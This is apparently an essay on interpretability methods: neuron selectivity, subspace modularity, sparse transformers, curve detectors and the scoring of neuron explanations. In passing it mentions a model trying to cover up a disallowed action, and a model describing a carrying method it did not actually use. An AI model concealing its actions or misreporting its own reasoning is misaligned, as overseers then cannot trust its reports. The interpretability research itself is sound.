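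Suppose a layer has only two neurons, without ReLU, and has to pass on three features of a text: whether it is in French, whether it mentions a colour, and whether it contains a date. The network can assign each feature its own direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart.

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Colour | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Date | −0.5 | −0.87 |

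To read a feature, a later neuron multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that feature's row, adds the products and applies ReLU. If the text only mentions a colour, the reading for colour is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The readings for French and date are both −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. So two neurons can pass on three features without error if only one is present at a time. If the text is in French and mentions a colour, the readings for French and colour are each 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are present, the activations cancel and every reading is 0. The scheme therefore suits features that rarely occur together.

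We can't describe either neuron's job in terms of one feature. Setting neuron 1 to zero removes the French reading and lowers the other two to 0.75. Setting neuron 2 to zero doesn't change the French reading but makes colour and date indistinguishable.

Rotating the layer can't separate the three features, because a two-dimensional space has at most two independent directions. In the earlier network, which stored two digits in two neurons, a rotation could separate them. Individual neurons are hard to label in both networks, but only superposition also casts doubt on finding a separate direction for every feature. Researchers have tried to recover the overlapping features by learning more directions than the layer has dimensions, though the individual features can change from one training run to the next.

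### Selective neurons and important neurons

Even a neuron that responds to only one kind of thing may not matter much to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on image classifiers. They measured each unit's *class selectivity* as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class it responds to most and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 4 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 3/5 = 0.6. A score of 0 means that the unit responds equally to every class, and a score of 1 means that it responds to only one.

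They then set each unit to zero and measured how much worse the network did on test images. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a larger network that sorted photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for nearly all of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may mislead people about how a network works.

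However, the test can understate the importance of a unit that is active for only one class. Setting such a unit to zero changes nothing on images of the other nine classes, so it could be indispensable for recognising cats and still look unimportant in an average over all the test images. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle report in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* that removing category-selective units from their models caused selective recognition problems, which differed by category.

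A curve detector responds to curves in pictures of many things, so it would score low on class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues say that their results may not extend to selectivity for features. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites a study in which removing units that strongly preferred one orientation did more damage than removing units with weaker preferences. It also warns that removing one unit at a time can mislead when several units do the same job. Later parts of a network may also compensate for a removed unit.

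More recent work also tests whether selective units matter for predicting brain responses. In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) showed 35 trained networks the images that neuroscientists use to locate the brain areas for faces, bodies and scenes. They found units that strongly preferred each category, but found none in untrained networks at the same threshold. They then used the trained networks' activations to predict how those brain areas respond to photographs. Leaving out the selective units made little difference to the predictions, while using only those units made them substantially worse.

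Hu and colleagues cite Dipani and Ratan Murty's study, along with the one from 2018, as evidence that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance for the task. But Dipani and Ratan Murty didn't test whether the units matter to the network's own classifications, and a unit could be essential to those even if it is useless for predicting brain activity. Their results are more informative about the label "face-selective". Two sets of test images picked out very different units as face-selective, and these units exaggerated the difference between human and animal faces compared with the brain's face area.

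The evidence on selectivity therefore justifies doubting labels based only on neurons' responses, but it doesn't show that neurons perform no subtasks. Hu and colleagues note that in other experiments, changing interpretable neurons altered the network's behaviour. They recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis.

### Whether parts can have functions at all

The neuroscientist Romain Brette makes a more sweeping objection. He criticises the idea that neurons encode things, such as the position of a sound, for other neurons to decode. He argues that experimenters establish such a code without considering the animal's goals or how the neurons' activity affects its behaviour. He concludes that we can meaningfully ascribe functions to the organism but not to its components.

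Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, reply that some kinds of function, including Cummins's, don't involve goals. Where goals do matter, a part such as the heart can share the goal of the whole animal. Researchers can also take goals into account when working out what a neuron encodes.

Brette also objects that coding implies a chain of causes, from input to encoder to decoder to output, whereas the elements of a brain all affect one another at once, like the parts of a tent. Barack and Jaegle answer that each link in a loop can still be an encoder and a decoder, and that scientists routinely approximate such systems as a series of steps. The objection doesn't apply to the worked network, which has no loops, but it does apply to *recurrent networks*, which feed their activations back into themselves at every time step. However, we can turn a recurrent network's loop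 into a chain by writing out each time step as another layer.

The reply seems right but incomplete. Brette fairly objects to labels that ignore the downstream effects of a neuron's activity, but we can answer him by studying those effects. Barack and Jaegle defend the practice of giving functions to parts, which leaves open whether a particular network has suitable parts and whether they are neurons.

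### Separate subspaces without separate neurons

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, treat this as something to measure. They call a network modular with respect to two functions if researchers can damage either one without damaging the other. Neuroscientists call this pattern a *double dissociation*. The definition comes in three strengths:

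- *Unit-level modularity* requires the two functions to use separate sets of neurons.
- *Orthogonal modularity* requires only that some rotation of the activations puts the functions in separate subspaces.
- *Linear modularity* also allows stretching and shearing, within limits, so the subspaces needn't be at right angles.

A matrix Q turns a layer's activations h into z = Qh, and the coordinates of z divide into a block for function A, a block for function B and a remainder. For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues trained Q so that each block contained enough information for its own task. They then ran the network on new trials, set one block to zero at every time step and converted the result back into ordinary activations.

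One set of networks, each with 256 neurons, received noisy evidence about motion and colour, plus a signal indicating which of the two to report. The table shows the average accuracy of ten such networks with a general linear map.

| Part set to zero | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
| Colour subspace | 85% | 56% |
| Remainder | 72% | 72% |

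Their score for a double dissociation is the smaller of the two intended drops minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or 0 if that is negative. Here the intended drops are about 36 and 31 percentage points and the unintended ones about 4 and 3, so the score is roughly 0.28. This is a strong effect, because the networks could lose only about 37 points before reaching the 50% expected from guessing. Neuron groups and rotations both scored close to zero on this task, whatever the size of the subspaces.

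In another experiment, Saha and colleagues used networks that had learned eleven tasks and compared two with no steps in common: responding in the direction opposite a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Some of the networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and others used tanh, which squeezes each neuron's total input into the range from −1 to 1.

| Kind of part | Score with softplus | Score with tanh |
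|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces after a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Earlier researchers had concluded that tanh networks lacked modular structure because most of their neurons took part in both tasks. These figures suggest that the networks did have modular structure, but that it didn't correspond to separate groups of neurons. A more thorough search for neuron groups raised the tanh score only to 0.08. The search can miss the best solution, though, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. In the softplus networks, for example, the best linear map it found scored slightly lower than the best rotation, even though every rotation is a linear map.

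The controls are evidence against the worry that a flexible enough map could create a separation that isn't in the network. In the motion and colour networks, random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010. Pairs of tasks that share much of their computation never scored above about 0.05, even with the most favourable settings.

The evidence for vision and language models is weaker. The experiments on those models tested which images or sentences were closest together in each subspace, although Saha and colleagues write in the abstract that content separates from style, and syntax from meaning, "under subspace ablation". In one vision model, an image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace were 16 times as likely to share its style as its nearest neighbours in the content subspace. For groups of neurons, the ratio was 1.1.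 This shows that a linear map can separate the information, but not that the model uses one subspace to recognise objects and the other for style. Saha and colleagues list a behavioural test of that as a next step.

For the recurrent networks, the result refutes the inference from "no neuron is specialised" to "no part is specialised". It also counts against Brette's stronger claim, at least for these networks. But it supports the narrower view that neurons are the wrong bearers, since the experiment shows subspaces doing the job instead. This substantially changes the functional reading. To remove the motion subspace, researchers must first find the right map and then alter many neurons at once.

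Even with subspaces, the blocks can't have more dimensions in total than the layer has neurons, so no choice of Q could separate the three features that shared two neurons. Saha and colleagues distinguish superposition, which concerns how features share space, from modularity, which concerns whether researchers can disrupt functions separately. A network could have two separate subspaces with many overlapping features inside each.

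Another difficulty is that the experiments separated whole tasks, whereas a subtask is a step within a task. A subspace that the network needs for judging motion but not colour might hold the motion evidence, add it up over time or prepare the response. Double dissociation doesn't distinguish such steps well, because removing any necessary step makes the same answers wrong. In the worked network, setting H₁ and H₂ to zero makes eight of the sixteen answers wrong, and so does setting H₃ and H₄ to zero. We have to compare which eight answers are wrong in each case to see that the two pairs of neurons do different things.

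### Sharing out the credit

Perhaps each neuron contributes a little to many things, and we should measure those contributions. *Who Does What in Deep Learning* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) measures them with the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are units and the winnings are, for example, the network's accuracy. A unit's Shapley value is the average change in accuracy when it is switched on, taken over every possible order of switching on the units one by one. This handles redundancy better than removing units one at a time, because a unit with a duplicate still gets credit in the orders where it is switched on before its duplicate.

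Dixit and colleagues applied the method to small networks that classify handwritten digits and found that the training procedure affected how widely contributions were distributed across neurons. When training included a penalty on large weights, a few neurons became hubs that contributed to classifying several digits. Removing the top 40 of 200 neurons reduced such a network's accuracy to chance, and removing the other 160 made no difference. Without the penalty, accuracy was still 50% after the top 40 were removed. Some neurons in the unpenalised networks improved accuracy on certain digits and reduced it on others.

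They also studied Mixtral 8x7B, a language model whose layers each contain eight alternative blocks called experts and a router that chooses among them for each token. One expert in an early layer mattered for arithmetic, identifying languages and recalling capital cities. Average accuracy was 87.8% with this expert in place and fell by 16% when it was removed, while removing the other seven experts in its layer had little effect. On a set of school maths problems, removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy by 14%, and removing only the least useful one raised it slightly.

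Engineers can use these results to see which parts they could delete, but a part's share of the credit doesn't identify the subtask it performs. When all four neurons in the worked network's first hidden layer are set to zero, the network always answers "same" and gets 50% right. With all four working, it gets 100%. The four neurons share the 50-point difference, and by symmetry each gets 12.5. These equal shares don't show that H₁ belongs with H₂ and not with H₃, or that the task involves matching.

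Removing H₁ and H₂ together leaves 50% accuracy, but removing H₁ and H₃ leaves 62.5%, so the damage depends on which neurons are removed together. Shapley values hide this pattern by averaging over the removals. Calculating a separate share for each digit or domain, as Dixit and colleagues do, recovers some of the detail. But even a full list of which answers a unit helps with wouldn't show how it helps. The important expert in Mixtral might carry out some step that all the tasks require, or it might only keep the activations within the range that later layers need.

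### Training networks to have separable parts

Another response to the sceptics is to change the networks. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code with most weights forced to zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, which left about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily take part in many computations, and spreading one concept over many neurons uses up scarce connections.

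They tested the models on twenty simple tasks, each with a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still did well when they fixed every activation outside the circuit at its average value. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

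One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has two steps:

1. In an early layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

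These are subtasks in the full sense, and the units that perform them are ordinary parts of the network. Such readings can also predict something new. In a different circuit, a model decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

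Even here the parts aren't wholly devoted to one job. The quotation-mark circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. Some units kept the same meaning across all the training data, but others didn't. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of individual non-zero weights are interpretable, far more than in ordinary models. It also cautions that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

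Making a model of a given size sparser makes it less capable. Gao and colleagues say that sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run and are unlikely ever to match the best models. They had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They took about a day to understand each circuit by hand, and did so for only three tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple.

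So individual neurons can perform subtasks, and whether they do depends partly on how the network is trained. This gives little support to labelling neurons in a network trained in the usual way. Gao and colleagues have begun training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two, but they describe the results as preliminary.

### The aim of explaining whole networks

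For years, Anthropic's interpretability team hoped to understand entire networks by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has shifted towards research likely to help with AI safety within about 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and other work is more urgent because models have behaved badly in ways that need investigating and newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

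These decisions reflect what the teams think is practical and useful, so they are only indirect evidence about whether networks have parts with separate jobs. But they make the sceptics' point about neurons less damaging. Someone investigating why a model tried to cover up a disallowed action needs to read a few of its internal states correctly, which doesn't require finding a job for every neuron.

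## Whether an input–output profile is enough

To read even a few of a network's internal states correctly, researchers need evidence, and most of them start by recording what activates a unit. If a neuron responds to pictures of curves and to little else, they call it a curve detector. Written out, the reasoning is:

1. On the inputs we tested, the unit responds as something that solves subtask S would.
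2. So it responds that way on all the inputs that belong to the task.
3. So it performs S for the network.

We never test every input, so claim 2 may be false even if claim 1 is true. Claim 3 may also be false even if claim 2 is true, as K₃ in the first worked network illustrates. On binary digits, K₃ is 1 when the first pair differs and 0 when it matches, as we would expect from something that checks the first pair. But removing K₃ changes none of the sixteen answers, and H₁ and H₂ have already done the check before K₃ receives anything.

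### How many functions fit a record

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known illustration of how little a finite record settles in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, published in 1982. He imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57, and defines a function called "quus":

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum this person has done fits quus as well as plus. They will say 125 when asked for 68 + 57. But a sceptic can ask why 125 rather than 5 agrees with what they meant by "plus" all along, since both fit their past answers equally well. Changing the 57 or the 5 in the definition of quus gives as many other rivals to plus as we like.

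Testing a unit on only some of its inputs doesn't settle which function it computes. Suppose we have checked a yes-or-no unit on twelve of the sixteen inputs to the comparison task. It could output yes or no on each of the other four, so 2⁴ = 16 different functions fit what we have seen. For black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10³⁰, and no experiment will cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

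Networks are easier than people in one respect, because the weights determine what a unit would do on any input. We can always test the unit on an input where two descriptions disagree, as "plus" and "quus" do on 68 + 57. We are unsure only which short description fits all its responses. Most rival descriptions are as contrived as quus, and we can reasonably ignore them until we have evidence for them. The rivals that cause problems in practice are as natural as the label itself, such as "clock" instead of "curve".

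Kripke also thought that a complete record of how someone would answer wouldn't be enough, because people are disposed to make mistakes. A device that gives wrong sums for large numbers could be a faulty adder or a perfect computer of something else. Running the unit on more inputs doesn't help with this problem, and the same problem arose when H₂ was stuck at 0.

### The curve detectors

One of the most thorough attempts to establish what a unit does from its responses dates from 2020. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier that was already about five years old. They pointed out that people who call a neuron a curve detector may be making any of four claims:

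- *Causality*: the neuron responds to curves themselves, and not to something that tends to accompany them.
- *Generality*: it responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
- *Purity*: it has no meaningful second function.
- *Family*: the neurons between them cover every orientation.

They began with *feature visualisation*, in which an optimiser adjusts the pixels of an image to maximise a neuron's activation. The resulting images always showed curves, even when the optimisation also favoured variety. This is good evidence about what activates the neuron most strongly, but the neuron could still respond weakly to something quite different.

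In tests on ordinary photographs, a neuron called 3b:379 was active in 11% of cases. Curves like the one in the visualisation activated it most strongly, while curves that were too flat or slightly misaligned activated it more weakly. Straight lines tended to leave its total input near zero, and curves turned more than 45 degrees away made that total strongly negative.

Many of the photographs that most activated the neuron were of clocks, so a serious alternative explanation was that it detected clocks. To test this, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied the activations in the previous layer by the neuron's incoming weights, which shows how much each earlier neuron contributed. They then made pictures of what excited the main contributors, and the pictures showed curves.

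One of them also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into "curve", "imperfect curve", "opposing curve" and "unrelated". His labels matched the strength of the neuron's response well, but some images activated the neuron although he had seen no curve in them. When the team drew what excites the earlier neurons that contributed to the response, many of these images turned out to contain subtle curves. The team suggests that the neuron is better than a person at finding curves. This may be right, but the method is biased towards that conclusion, because some of the earlier neurons are curve detectors too, and a picture of what excites them will tend to contain curves.

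The purity claim has the weakest support. Strong activations are rare, and most images labelled as curves produced a weak response or none, which Cammarata and colleagues attribute partly to labelling errors. They therefore weighted each activation level by how often it occurs, to estimate roughly how much it affects the rest of the network. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves supplied 55% of the neuron's output, and the researchers attribute the rest to mislabelled images and noise.

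Photographs contain few clear curves and don't come with measurements, so the team also drew curves themselves. Some of these drawings activated the neuron 24 standard deviations above its average. It responded to a wide range of radii, and colour made little difference. As the team rotated a curve, one neuron's activation fell while the next one's rose. They also drew angles to test whether the neuron responded to anything with the right orientation. It responded to angles with one side along its preferred curve, and its response grew as they rounded the corner. The drawings also revealed a weakness, because barely perceptible changes could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

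Drawings alone could mislead. Judging by drawings, one neuron in the next layer seems to detect upward curves, with some odd responses at other angles. Photographs suggest that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen from the side, which explains the odd responses.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a replacement for the network's curve detectors by hand, using what they had learned about how the network builds curves out of lines and edges. The hand-set neurons approximated the original ones on drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations, but did less well with colours and textures. This would probably not have worked if the researchers had misunderstood how the network detects curves. The test still only compares responses on a finite set of drawings, and it can't show that the network uses the curve detectors' output. As evidence of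 such use, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Zoom In*, point to later neurons that take input from the curve detectors and respond to shapes made of curves, such as circles.

The case for these neurons is strong because different kinds of evidence support the same conclusion and because the researchers looked for rival explanations. Studying ten neurons also took them months.

### A complete profile for addition

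Researchers can test every possible input when the task is adding two small numbers, which they can't do with photographs. In March 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team first trained a replacement for part of the model, made of many units, called features, that are each active only occasionally. To study addition, they gave the model prompts such as "calc: 36+59=" for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and plotted each feature's activation on a grid with one number along each axis.

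The plots show recognisable patterns. A feature that depends only on the first number gives stripes parallel to one side of the plot, and one that depends on the sum gives diagonal lines. A feature that is active only when the two numbers end in particular digits, such as 6 and 9, gives a lattice of isolated points.

A full grid can rule out descriptions of a feature that a list of examples would leave open. If a feature is active whenever one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, it is active on 200 of the 10,000 pairs. The answer ends in 5 for all of these, so someone who saw only those pairs could reasonably call it an "ends in 5" feature. But the full grid contains 1,000 pairs whose answer ends in 5, and the feature is inactive on 800 of them, including 32 + 43.

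For this range of numbers and this way of writing the question, the grid leaves no untested cases where the feature could depart from the pattern, as quus departs from addition. But the grid doesn't show what the rest of the model does with the feature. It would look the same whether the feature supplied the last digit of the answer or only recorded how the two numbers ended.

The team settled this by tracing effects. They estimated how strongly each feature drives later features and the answer, and they test such estimates by suppressing or swapping features in the model itself. They found two paths for 36 + 59. One works out roughly how large the sum is and arrives at something near 92. The other passes through the feature for 6 and 9, and makes an answer that ends in 5 more likely. Together they give 95. (When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, a method that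 would have produced the same sums.)

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, including a citation where the model had to work out a year from a journal's volume number. The 10,000 sums could not have shown this. It makes this interpretation of the feature more convincing, because the citation also requires adding numbers that end in 6 and 9.

### How a dataset can create a pattern

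Most researchers lack a full grid and instead look at the examples that activate a unit most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for a neuron in BERT's last layer. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the top examples were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, the same neuron's top examples were historical statements that began with a date, and in novels they were sentences about a character taking something out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Each set looked like clear evidence of what the neuron detects, but the three had nothing obvious in common.

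To find out how typical this was, researchers showed people sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set had a pattern. The people didn't know whether a set contained top examples or random sentences.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 80% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 82% |
| Random choice | 14% |

The neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections. Random directions also had patterns among their top examples, which is a more serious problem because nobody would expect a random mixture of neurons to perform a subtask. A pattern among a unit's top examples is therefore hardly any evidence that the unit is special.

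Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each collection of text occupies its own region of activation space. Similarly, the ten most northerly houses in a town are probably near one another, so they may share an age and style, though not because they are in the north. The most northerly houses in another town will resemble one another in some other way.

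"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" leaves open whether BERT has meaningful directions. For some neurons, particular words became steadily more or less common as activation rose, and this held in all four datasets. The paper recommends testing any interpretation on several datasets, which is easy and would have immediately shown that the song-title interpretation didn't hold across them.

### Explanations that language models write

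In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labelling of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. GPT-4 read excerpts that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. It then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other excerpts. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 explanations from the 0.6% that GPT-4 scored highest, all at 0.8 or above. They measured *precision*, the share of phrases covered by the explanation that activate the neuron, and *recall*, the share of activating phrases that the explanation covers. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday",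 and also to part of a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Within this group, higher scores from GPT-4 were not associated with more accurate explanations.

A poor explanation can get a high score because the score was computed from ten excerpts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and the explanation is "2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but this will lower the score only if at least one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

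Huang and colleagues also took groups of neurons whose explanations mentioned a concept, such as locations, and copied their activations from one input to another. On most tasks, this changed the answer as expected about as often as copying the activations of the same number of random neurons. The expected change was much more common when they chose neurons by measuring which ones responded to the concept. So responses can help find units that matter, but the written summaries of the responses were inaccurate in this case.

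Many later evaluations choose examples in a similar way. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trains models so that only a few neurons are active at a time. To test the explanation of each neuron, it gives a language model the explanation with ten examples on which the neuron is active and ten on which it is silent, and measures the fraction the language model classifies correctly. The sparse model scored 0.866, and an ordinary model that predicts text equally well scored 0.605. Guessing would score 0.5.

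An explanation can score well on such a test even when it is far too broad. Imagine a neuron that responds only to names of animals, which are 0.1% of the words in some text, and an explanation that says "nouns". Suppose 20% of the other words are nouns. The explanation is right about all ten active examples and, on average, eight of the ten silent ones, so it scores 90%. In the text itself, only about one noun in 200 would activate the neuron. The comparison between the two models may still be informative, since both were scored on the same test, but 0.866 doesn't measure how much of a neuron's behaviour the explanations capture.

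The choice of examples affects the score. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores on random excerpts alone than on a mixture of top and random ones. (A *sparse autoencoder* is an extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.) The autoencoder's features still scored higher than the alternatives on random excerpts.

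### Which scores detect a bad label

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared eighteen ways of scoring an explanation. They start with a neuron that responds to pets. When tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it is active on only the dogs and the cat. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that both contain the concept and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

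| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The label "animal" has perfect recall although it is too broad, and "dog" and "cat" have perfect precision although they are too narrow. The usual practice of showing people a neuron's top examples and asking whether the label fits them measures only recall.

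Two tests can check a score that rates how well a label describes a neuron. Both start from the best available label. One deletes a random half of the inputs the label covers, and the other adds random inputs until it covers twice as many. A good score should fall in both cases. In experiments on vision and language models and on simulated neurons, a score passed if it fell for more than 90% of neurons every time.

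| Result | Scores |
|---|---|
| Pass both tests | Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU, AUPRC |
| Mainly fail to detect labels that are too narrow | precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC, mean activation difference |
| Mainly fail to detect labels that are too broad | recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, correlations on a mixture of top and random examples |
| Fail both tests | accuracy, Spearman correlation |
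| Inconclusive | WPMI, inverse AUPRC |

(F1 combines precision and recall. AUC measures how well the label separates active inputs from silent ones, and AUPRC does the same with more weight on rare cases. The inverse versions swap the roles of the label and the neuron.)

Most of the failures occur because the concepts are rare. If a concept appears in one input in a thousand, doubling the number of inputs its label covers adds only one wrong input in a thousand, which hardly affects accuracy. Correlation passes on randomly chosen inputs but fails on a mixture of top-activating and random ones, which is consistent with what Huang and colleagues found about GPT-4's scores.

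Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the scores on neurons whose function they knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer, which represent its classes. Correlation was best at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones. They think a good score must pass the two tests, but that passing them is not sufficient. All the scores measure only what activates a unit, so K₃ would get a perfect score as a detector of mismatches in the first pair.

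Even a good score needs enough data. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how far a measured score can be from the true one. For accuracy on n randomly sampled inputs, the error is at most

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, that is 0.014. For IoU, only inputs where the concept is present or the neuron is active count towards n. If that is one input in a thousand, n falls to 10 and the bound rises to 0.43, which is too loose to be of much use. It gets worse if we pick the best of many candidate labels, because one of them may fit by luck. With a thousand candidates, the two bounds are 0.023 and 0.73.

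The guarantee applies only to inputs of the kind sampled. From ten thousand Quora questions, we can learn a lot about how a BERT neuron responds to Quora questions, but nothing about how it responds to text from novels. The guarantee also concerns averages, so it can hold even if there is a quus-like exception that rarely comes up.

A single label may be the wrong format for describing a neuron. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used several language-model agents to split each neuron's strongest examples into groups and describe each group separately. They found an average of about two to five meanings per neuron, depending on the model and layer, though the exact number partly reflects how they grouped the examples. If a neuron has several meanings, a single label will either omit some of them or be so vague that it covers far too much.

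### Accurate descriptions of untrained networks

An explanation can also be accurate without giving a reason to assign a subtask. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies of them with random weights. A language model then generated explanations for a sample of features from each and used them to classify whether the right words were highlighted in pieces of text.

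In many settings, the scores for trained and random networks were similar, especially for the larger models. In a control that replaced each word's input with fresh random numbers every time the word appeared, the scores were close to chance.

This can happen even if the explanations were correct. Random weights don't destroy the information in the input, so a feature of a random network may respond reliably to one word, and "responds to this word" is then a correct explanation. But a random network doesn't solve any task, so its features can't perform subtasks of one. Steps 1 and 2 are therefore true, and step 3 is false.

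Heap and colleagues found a difference between the trained and random models that the scores did not reflect. Features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of words, as we might expect if they stood for something more abstract, while those in the random models still responded to only one word or a few. Heap and colleagues stress that sparse autoencoders may still find meaningful features in trained models, and object only to treating a high average score as proof that they have.

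The same problem affects the choice of directions within a trained model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders in which either the directions or the patterns that activate them stayed at or near random values. Explanations of these autoencoders scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. Bolukbasi and colleagues had earlier found a similar result with random directions in BERT.

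Korznikov and colleagues also tested effects by measuring how precisely changing features edits the model's answers, and the partly random versions did as well as the others (0.73 and 0.72). Adding a test of effects therefore does not guarantee that arbitrary units will be caught. It matters whether the test checks for the specific change that the reading predicts.

### What a unit reads and what it writes

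All the explanations so far are *input-based*, which means they describe what activates a unit. An *output-based* description says how the unit's activity affects later units or the answer. The two can differ greatly. For the addition feature, the input-based description is "the numbers end in 6 and 9", and the output-based one is "the answer ends in 5".

The input and output sides of a neuron's profile both depend on the network's weights, so researchers have tried to read them directly from the weights, without choosing a dataset. Comparing a neuron's incoming or outgoing weights with a language model's vocabulary gives every token a score. If a few tokens have extreme scores, this suggests that the neuron has a clear meaning, but most neurons mix several meanings.

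In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) separate the mixture with a method called ROTATE. It rotates a neuron's weights slightly until a few tokens stand out as much as possible, sets those tokens aside and repeats this fifty times. Each result is a "channel", which they treat as one of the neuron's meanings. They find the channels without running any text through the model, but they use text to describe them.

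Avrahamy and colleagues checked the input side by having a language model write examples that fit a channel's description and examples that didn't. A channel passed if the fitting examples activated the neuron more on average. Between 46% and 71% of channels passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 33% to 49% of descriptions from sparse autoencoders. The channels did clearly better, but the test compares mean activations, which Oikarinen and colleagues found to be poor at detecting labels that are too narrow. For example, "black cats" would pass for a neuron that responds to all cats. Avrahamy and colleagues partly make up for this by also measuring how much of a neuron's range of activation the channels explain. The scores were 0.49 to 0.60.

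Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, is more cautious about weights. On the small language model he studied most closely, he used a unit's incoming weights to recover 58.9% of the eight tokens that drive it most, thirty-seven times what chance would give. Further down the list, the method did worse than chance. Roughly three quarters of what drives a unit had no name in the vocabulary. On the output side, the weights alone narrowed what a unit writes no further than a seventh of the vocabulary, so he names it from the predictions the unit actually drives.

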